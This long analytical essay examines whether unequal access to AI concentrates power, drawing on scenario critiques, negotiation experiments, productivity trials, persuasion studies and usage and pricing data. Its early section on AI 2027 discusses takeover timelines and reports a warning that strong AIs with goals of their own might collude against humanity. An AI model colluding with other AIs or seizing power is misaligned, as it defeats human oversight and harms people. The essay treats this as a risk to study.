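A scenario like this can show that a sequence of events is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not how probable it is. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 17% chance. Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. But even if one story is improbable, its ending may not be, because other sequences of events may lead to it.

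*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. These can expose gaps in a scenario, but they don't measure how likely it is. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures and says progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. Some of it has held up well. In the scenario, the leading company doubles its pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic was also about double, though METR measured something different. The assumption of a single clear leader looks weaker, since there may be five to seven companies at the top, according to Big Technology.

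*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which investors lose interest and AI changes the economy only gradually. A private lead would matter much less in that world, because other companies would have years to catch up.

### Can the second-best AI defend everyone else?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in people's homes.

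Buterin applies this to the engineered plague in the story's deadly ending. Better air could reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it 18-fold, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one person on average and die out. Even an imperfect defence might deter an attack if it created a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

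The argument also covers hacking and persuasion. If only attackers have an AI that finds software flaws, they will find many, but if programmers have it too, they can fix the flaws before release. Similarly, a listener's own AI, even if slightly weaker, could warn them about a persuasive AI's tricks. Buterin concludes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so spreading the technology helps maintain a balance of power.

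This supports broad access, but not necessarily access rented from a company. Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Someone who rents a defensive AI from the company they need protection from could lose it when they need it most.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that power would probably be concentrated before these defences existed. In AI 2027's more hopeful ending, for example, the American AI companies merge. Kokotajlo also thought a six-month lead was probably too big for the defenders to overcome, and would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need an AI that reliably served human interests, and making it reliable might set that company back more than three months.

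Tom Davidson, a researcher on Forethought's coup study, answered in the same discussion that a six-month delay seemed acceptable, because an AI takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years. Suppose the leader needs two years to build enough factories and robots to overpower everyone else. A rival six months behind would then have 18 months to respond with equally good AI. If the leader needs only three months, the rival would be too late. Davidson saw this as a reason not to merge all developers into one project. But having several AIs doesn't guarantee a balance of power. Lukas Finnveden warned that if all the strongest AIs had goals of their own, they might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

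### A company against its government

A private company with a large lead would still be subject to a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) asks whether the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. It considers a private company less likely to do so than a national project or a group of governments, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful.

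These advantages depend on timing. A government that notices the lead while the company still relies on ordinary data centres and power lines can send in the police. In the story about the drone army, the government acts only after the company has its own robots and factories. Forethought thinks the danger grows if AI progress is very fast, continues for a long time, and needs little help from outside the project. A company that can hide its best model has a better chance of building its own robots and factories before the government acts.

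If the government takes over the best AI, power may become more concentrated, because the state would then control both that AI and the army. Forethought expects such a takeover to be hasty and to exclude other countries. Those countries could demand a copy of the model by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for chipmaking.

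## Experiments: unequal agents and unequal users

The scenarios assume that people with better AI can turn it into money and influence at other people's expense. Experiments can test parts of this assumption on a small scale. Some give people AI agents of different quality that bargain with each other on their behalf. Others give everyone the same AI and measure who gains most.

### A market with two grades of agent

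Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. It worked as follows:

1. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate.
2. Each participant got a budget of $100 and an agent with instructions based on the interview.
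3. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system. Their users could not step in or approve a deal.
4. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.
5. Participants rated the results of all four markets without knowing how they differed. They then learned that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and exchanged the goods.

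In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the two mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the mean price. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

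The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, the two price effects together would be worth about $14 a week to someone with Opus. The price estimates are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 came from that rather than from tougher bargaining, although the seller benefited either way.

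People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This difference could easily be chance, but the test was weak, because at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If people can't tell that they are getting worse deals, they have no reason to change provider or demand new rules.

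Users' instructions mattered less than the model their agent ran on. Agents told to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell an item. They got higher prices, but almost entirely because their users had asked for more to begin with.

The participants were coworkers who volunteered and traded mostly cheap things. Outside the experiment, a seller who gets a poor offer can try another website, but these agents had only one market. Both models came from Anthropic, which earns more when customers choose the better one. Anyone could rent either model, so the experiment measured the gap between a cheap rented model and an expensive one. It did not measure the gap between rented models and an owner's private model, which could be larger or smaller.

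### Does the better model always win?

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses, without human participants. The seller knew an estimated wholesale price, and the buyer had a budget. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bought from a weaker seller, it paid 7% to 14% less than when it bought from a copy of itself. Weaker models that bought from R1 paid only 1% to 2% more than R1 paid when buying from its copy. In this setting, having a weak agent therefore cost sellers much more than it cost buyers.

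Weak models also disobeyed their users. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, broke its user's budget limit in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for R1. Some models acting as buyers revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the list price. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested more recent models in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, and delay reduced both sides' payoffs. Between two models from the same company, the stronger one did better. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the gains from trade when it bought from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35% when it bought from GPT-5.2.

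When models from different companies bargained, general ability was a poor guide to how well they did. Against other companies' leading models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the gains as a buyer, while Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% as a seller. This helps renters who can choose between providers, because the owner of the most capable model doesn't necessarily have the best negotiator. But an owner could train a private model specifically to bargain, and neither experiment tested such a model.

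Renters can also improve their results by changing the agent's instructions. Liang and Xu varied how much each agent believed it would lose from delay. In the negotiations between the two GPT models, buyers got about 67% of the gains when they were the patient side and 26% when the sellers were. This difference was more than twice as large as the effect of switching models. A user can tell an agent to act more patient than the user is, but the agents in this experiment knew each other's settings, and a real opponent might not believe the act. A supplier that has to pay wages soon also can't wait as long as a company with plenty of cash, however its agent is told to act.

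In 19% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the leading models never did. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking profits before an agent signs. The check would be cheap, so customers who can't afford a better model could still avoid the worst losses.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two broader remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with agents of similar ability. A large shop with an excellent agent would have little reason to agree to the credentials. The paper also predicts that agents will help people in some ways, particularly by weakening the power of online platforms over their users. Even a mediocre agent may save its user more by comparing 50 shops than it loses in haggling with one of them.

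### When the same assistant helps weaker workers most

Other researchers kept the AI the same and compared its users. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), productivity rose by 15% on average, and less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. The quality of the most experienced workers' work sometimes fell.

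The assistant, which used an early GPT model, seems to have spread the best workers' methods to everyone else. Novices became more productive, but the company also came to depend less on its best workers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of local knowledge describes this kind of transfer, which can strengthen headquarters even as it makes workers more equal.

A randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer-service workers, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks in early 2024. About half got an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to it reduced the time to identify a problem by 8% and slightly raised customers' ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem.

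The workers with the lowest earlier ratings improved most. Ratings fell among the top fifth, and more of their customers had to return. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted these workers' routines, since they handled several chats at once and took longer to get back to each one. The gap narrowed partly because the best workers did worse, and a company could avoid that decline by letting them work without the tool.

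Trials with programmers suggest the same. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at three large companies. Their average productivity rose by 26%, but junior developers got most of the gain. In a smaller trial by METR, AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19% on projects they knew well, though the developers thought they had worked faster. These trials used models from early 2025 or before, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones.

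Most of this evidence compares people who do the same job. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) points out that AI can reduce differences within such a group without necessarily reducing those between people with different levels of education. Differences between education levels probably matter more for the distribution of power. Even call centre workers who all perform equally well can have a very unequal relationship with the centre's owner.

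### When stronger users gain more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues found the opposite pattern among business owners in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, they gave a randomly chosen group an adviser based on GPT-4, a 2023 model. The paper's published version reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while the strongest may have gained more than 15%.

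The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. If an AI suggests cutting prices, advertising and stocking a new product, the owner still has to judge which of these suits the business. The customer-service workers had an easier choice, because their employer had already decided what the AI was for and the tool suggested the next message. This may explain why AI helped weaker workers but harmed weaker owners.

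Knowing how to use AI can matter even among capable firms. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Researchers told some of the start-ups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The start-ups given this information found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The increase was largest among the top tenth, so the information probably widened the gap between the best start-ups and the others.

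The firms that got the information also sought about 40% less outside investment, but did not want fewer workers. AI might therefore shift power from investors to successful founders.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either an AI or traditional materials. Skill in getting useful answers from the AI and checking them predicted who gained most from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People without this skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving participants diagrams of the main concepts made the results more equal, so training can narrow the gap.

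Observational data on new companies are similarly mixed. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which covers 12.8 million new firms in China, finds that more companies started after ChatGPT's release in regions with more AI expertise. Small and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that more people started ventures alone, but teams' share of the highest-ranked ventures rose. Both studies compare periods before and after AI arrived, so other changes may have contributed. If AI did cause these patterns, it makes it easier for newcomers to enter a market but not to rank among the top ventures.

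### Little evidence yet on agents

Most of these trials tested assistants, but Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that AI that can work alone will favour experts instead. Few experiments can test this prediction. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (January 2026) noted that little real-world evidence existed on how developers with different levels of experience work with coding agents.

Limited evidence suggests that the gains from AI depend on users' prior experience. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites a 2026 study in which experienced developers got most of the gains from AI and early-career developers benefited little. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) finds that coding agents sped up software projects only if the developers had not used AI tools before. The agents also made the code more complex, which favors teams with people who can check it.

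*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. AI raised people's earnings by $1.58 a minute on tasks that mainly needed analysis. On tasks that required several actions with outside tools, the increase was only $0.34 and could have been due to chance. This reflects how limited AI was at such work in 2025, and agents of late 2026 could easily produce a different result. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent built for IT administrators and found gains that varied between tasks. These results don't settle whether agents help experts more than novices.

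### Complaints and cover letters

In a contest, a person's gain from AI depends on whether others have it too. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed more than 1.1 million complaints about American financial companies from the database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes complaints on to the companies. By March 2024, detection software was classifying almost 10% of new complaints as probably AI-written. AI use was at first highest in areas where more people spoke a language other than English at home.

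Companies offered some remedy, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49% of the probable AI cases and 40% of the probable human ones. These data are observational, and people who use AI may differ from those who don't. Shin and colleagues therefore used differences in internet access and language between neighbourhoods to isolate the effect of AI, which they estimated at 6.9 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if those differences affect the outcome through AI use alone. They found no significant link between the neighbourhood measures and companies' decisions before ChatGPT existed, which supports that assumption.

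In three experiments, 1,010 people played the part of complaint handlers. They were more likely to grant a remedy when the complaint was worded more clearly and professionally, even when the facts were the same. AI thus let ordinary customers write like professionals, as large companies already could.

The advantage may not last once most complaints are equally well written. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, four times as many as in 2023. It reports misuse of the complaint system by credit-repair firms and others but doesn't establish how much AI contributed to the increase. If AI makes complaints nearly effortless to write, though, companies may spend less time on each one, and people with serious problems could have more trouble getting attention.

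Something like this has happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used observational data from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short projects. Before AI writing tools, a carefully tailored application was a sign of effort and ability. On jobs with bids between $30 and $250, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Once AI tools were common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully.

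Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website's introduction of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only subscribers to its more expensive plans could use the tool. Cui and colleagues compared how results changed for people with and without access. Access made letters more tailored and seemed to raise the chance of an employer's reply by 5%, but the effect on replies was not robust.

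The effect on the whole market was clearer. The correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. People who still wrote careful letters themselves therefore lost some of the benefit. Employers relied more on reputation scores based on past work, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%.

AI made newcomers' cover letters look better just as letters became less useful for getting work. Established workers' reputations were a complementary asset that AI couldn't imitate. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring during the five months after the launch, whereas Galdin and Silbert's simulation predicts 5% lower wages. In practice, employers still got some information from letters, and the effects of losing it may take longer to appear.

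### Political persuasion: what owners and renters control

Unequal access to AI could also affect elections, if the best models are much better at changing people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group.

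The experiments varied both the models and how they were used. Some of the differences depend on the developer's decisions, while others are open to customers:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Any customer |
| Giving it personal information about the listener | 0.4 | Any customer with the data |
| Choosing the best of many replies, closed models | 0.6 | Customers with enough data and compute |
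| Choosing the best of many replies, open-weight models | 2.3 | Anyone with enough data and compute |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | OpenAI, through its own training |
| Training with ten times as much compute | 1.6 (projected) | The developer |

The largest difference in persuasiveness was between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage. Only OpenAI could make this change, and it could have kept the more persuasive version to itself. Customers could get a gain about two-thirds as large by using a good prompt. The two gains come from different comparisons, so they don't show exactly how total persuasive power is divided between a model's owner and its customers.

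Choosing between a model's replies is a form of further training that doesn't require access to its weights. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change minds. The model talking to people then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. A large political party might collect that much data, but a local campaign probably couldn't. A provider could also forbid this use of its models.

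The same method raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version). An actor without a frontier model can therefore match an older frontier model, but the owner of a newer one could use the same technique.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a side effect of producing many claims quickly, so a campaign that checks its facts might be nearly as persuasive as one that doesn't.

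Only one side had an AI in these conversations. In an election, both sides could rent one, and their efforts might partly cancel out. A campaign without AI could try to compensate with skilled people, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that this would be difficult. AI was more persuasive in text conversations than human experts, who included elite debaters, four of them current or former world champions. This result makes access to some capable model look more important than access to the best one.

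### From small trials to power

Small differences in price can greatly affect a business's profit. Suppose a shop buys goods for $90 and sells them for $100. Weak sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment received 9.5% less on average, which would reduce the shop's income to $90.50 and its profit from $10 to 50 cents. If its competitors had better agents, it might soon have to close. A household would hardly notice overpaying by 2%, but collecting that extra 2% from millions of households would noticeably increase a merchant's income.

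People usually watch large deals more closely, so the losses may shrink as the stakes rise. But agents are especially useful for deals too small to be worth a person's time. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. A bias that is trivial in each contract could move a lot of money in total, and no individual supplier would have much reason to investigate it.

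Randomised trials can overstate the benefit of universal access because they compare people who get something with people who don't. Some of the start-ups that nearly doubled their revenue may have taken customers from companies that didn't get the same information, so the average gain might have been smaller if every start-up had received it. Cover letters are an extreme case because applicants compete for the same jobs.

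Time could make the effects larger or smaller. A small advantage may compound over several years, but users also learn, and the workers at Alibaba used their assistant more over the four weeks. Persuasion also fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, only about 40% of the change in opinion remained after a month, though a campaign that reached people in the week before an election would not need the change to last longer.

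None of these experiments gave one group a private model far better than any others could rent, and none let anyone use AI to change laws or command force. They also prevented most of the responses that limit power in ordinary life, where a seller who keeps losing can hire a better agent, join with other sellers or ask the government for help. In Project Deal, 46% of the participants who answered the question said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. A useful next experiment would tell people which model they had, let them pay for a better one, and run long enough to see whether the gap closes or only those already ahead choose to upgrade.

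## Usage data: who gets how much AI when it is sold widely

More than a billion people already use AI that runs on its provider's computers, so company figures show what broad access looks like outside an experiment. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeated the figure in October. The two totals can't be added together, because many people use both companies' AI and one total counts weekly users while the other counts monthly users.

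These totals also count light and heavy users equally. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day might use 5,000 tokens daily. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, about 950 of Anthropic's own AI agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours in September 2026 while searching biological data. At 5,000 tokens a day, the chatbot user would take about 115 years to use as many.

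Use can therefore grow much faster than the number of users. Google reported 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), so the number of users probably rose by around 5% by October. Over the same three months, API traffic rose by 40% to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). App users and API customers are different groups, but the comparison shows that a user count is a poor measure of how much AI people and companies use.

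Most users also pay nothing. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in 18. Fewer still use agents that carry out long tasks. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming, have about 35 million weekly users, or 3% of the company's total, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news report.

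### A few thousand customers pay for most of it

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to disclose how much its revenue depends on large customers. Sacra summarises the figures for the year to September:

| Customers | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | $2.2 million |
| Everyone else | About 40 million | $9.2 billion (26%) | $230 |

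The first group makes up 0.03% of customers, and spending is very unequal even within it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about 1,900 customers spent more than $1 million and about 250 spent more than $10 million. The other 10,000 large customers spent at most $1 million each, or at most $10 billion together. The top 1,900 must therefore have paid at least $16 billion, about 46% of Anthropic's revenue.

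Anthropic's largest customers have come to supply a somewhat smaller share of its revenue. Two customers each supplied 12% in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, though the top five together supplied about a quarter.

Payments for AI are more concentrated than its use, because one paying customer may serve many people. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and a coding app may pass on its users' requests under a single contract. But Deloitte's managers decide which employees get an account and what they may do with it, so it is partly right to count the firm as one customer when assessing who holds power.

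Anthropic is also an extreme case, because it sells mostly to businesses. OpenAI has far more consumers, and business customers supplied just over 40% of its revenue earlier in 2026. OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown by customer size, so outsiders cannot tell whether its revenue is as concentrated.

Besides being able to buy more, large customers can get lower prices and have more bargaining power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers businesses lower token prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years. A small firm that can't commit pays more per token. Most of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic has promised cloud companies hundreds of billions of dollars even if those customers leave. A customer that spends $1 billion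 a year therefore has a lot of bargaining power when it threatens to leave, while one that spends $230 has almost none.

Much of the growth comes from existing customers. Those who were already paying Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. New customers can sign up on the same published terms, but they start well behind companies that used that year to reorganise their work around AI.

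### Differences between countries, jobs and colleagues

Microsoft's report *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". Microsoft based its country estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. They are probably least reliable for countries where most people go online with phones that don't run Microsoft software. They also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

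Anthropic measures the amount of use, but only of its own models. The September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. If this held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. The gap in use may therefore be much larger than the gap in users that Microsoft reported. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or cheaper models, whose use Anthropic's data would miss.

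The sixth edition, from June 2026, covers use by the hour. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese summary, personal matters took up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. Outside office hours, well-paid occupations such as marketing and programming made up a larger share of work use, while secretarial and telephone-sales work made up a smaller one. Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so a student who asks for help with code is counted as a programmer. The index also doesn't show whether people in well-paid jobs gain more from each conversation or work longer hours.

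OpenAI's main study of consumers, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work by mid-2025. Educated users in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for their jobs. The study excluded business accounts and the API, where most messages are presumably about work. An index of Claude use and a study of ChatGPT's consumers can therefore give opposite impressions of what people use AI for, even if both are accurate about the people they cover.

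Colleagues with the same tool also differ widely in how much they use it. Among workers whose employers had bought ChatGPT for them, those at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). Since the employer paid for both, price can't explain much of this difference. Some jobs offer more uses for AI, and some people have learned to use it better. OpenAI sells more when light users catch up with heavy ones, so it has a reason to present the gap as lost productivity. The number of messages is also becoming a worse measure of use, because a single message can now start an agent on a day's work.

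### Rationing by price and by chips

Serving one more customer with ordinary software costs almost nothing, but an AI model needs chips for every answer, and chips working for one customer can't work for another at the same time. A provider can therefore offer its newest model to everyone and still have to limit how much each person gets, usually by charging more for the strongest models. Sacra lists Anthropic's API prices in autumn 2026. The last column shows the cost, at those prices, of a hypothetical task in which an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000.

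| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $12 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $30 |

A small firm can easily afford to run this task once on the strongest of the three models. A firm that ran it 1,000 times a day would pay about $11 million a year, enough to put it among Anthropic's roughly 250 largest customers. Discounts for reused text and non-urgent work would lower the bill, but the difference between the two firms would remain.

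OpenAI also charges extra for speed. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster for six times the standard price. GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra's ability at a fifth of Astra's standard price, so the fastest version of Astra costs 30 times as much as Sol at ordinary speed. A trading firm or a team defending a network under attack may have good reason to pay that much, but a student writing an essay does not.

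Anthropic's plans for individuals cost from $20 to $200 a month, with higher usage limits at higher prices. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan with 25 times the allowance of its Plus plan and reopened its $200 plan to new customers. 爱范儿 complained in the headline of *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) that OpenAI had halved usage allowances at the same event. A subscriber's access can therefore shrink even if the available models stay the same.

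Chips really are scarce, though companies also use price tiers to earn more from customers who can pay more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It would be unlikely to have done this if it had spare chips.

The price of any given ability falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching a fixed test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. The price of the best available model falls much less. Fable 5.1 costs the same as Fable 5 did in June 2026, though the input price of Anthropic's Opus models has fallen from $5 to $4.

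People who use AI for tasks that don't involve competing with anyone, such as translating a letter or learning algebra, gain almost as much from falling prices as the rich do, after a short wait. Falling prices are less help to people competing against someone with a better model, such as a tenant in a dispute with a landlord who has the newest one. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to give agents longer tasks, so total bills may rise. By June 2026, even businesses were showing signs of pushing back against the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

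### How far behind are open weights?

Customers who find a rented model too expensive, or who don't trust its owner, may be able to use an open-weight one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate combines many benchmarks, and a model can do well on those but be less reliable in long, messy work. It also covers only publicly available models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight equivalent appears three months later, users of open weights are six months behind the owner.

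Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as the Llama model that needed $200,000 worth of chips. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users will rent it. Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers a version that runs only in the United States and doesn't store customers' data, so customers can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China.

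Companies that build products on AI can gain the most from this. Cursor, a coding app that competes with its supplier Anthropic, built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier Kimi model from Moonshot. Cursor can train that model for its own purposes, and neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can switch it off. A company can also protect itself by moving to another closed model. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers.

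Open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge for work that a slightly older model does well. They help least with tasks where a lead of a few months is decisive, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software before anyone else does.

### Distillation

Rivals can also use rented access to improve their own models through distillation. If the stronger model is the teacher and the new one is the student, it works roughly as follows:

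1. The student's developer collects a large number of questions and tasks, for example programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher through an API or an app and saves the answers.
3. It removes bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to produce similar answers to similar tasks.
5. It tests the student, finds its weak points, and collects more examples in those areas.

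A developer can train a student model on a teacher model's answers without seeing the teacher's weights. This saves money because the teacher has already found good solutions that the student would otherwise have to discover through trial and error. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $100,000 at Fable 5.1's price for output, whereas developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the developer still needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it on, and staff who know which examples to collect. A student that only imitates its teacher will tend to stay behind it.

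In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but it can break the provider's terms. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In a November 2026 article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more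 of the credit. Developers could get better evidence by blocking distillation, if they can, and seeing whether the gap widens.

That is difficult, because a request made for distillation can look like any other programming question. It can also be expensive. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion. Only part of this, perhaps a small part, will have come from distillation.

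The answer matters to anyone relying on open weights as protection against private control. If American companies stopped selling their best models, customers would still have a good alternative as long as Chinese developers could keep up without American outputs. If those developers depend on distillation, their models would start to fall behind once the sales stopped.

### The developer as its own customer

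Counts of users and customers leave out the AI that developers use themselves. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 producing tokens for customers. Sacra's figures imply that it spent $8.9 billion on all computing and infrastructure, so about a quarter went to serving customers. Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion. The two accounts evidently classify costs differently, but in both, Anthropic spent far more on other computing, mainly to develop new models, than on serving customers.

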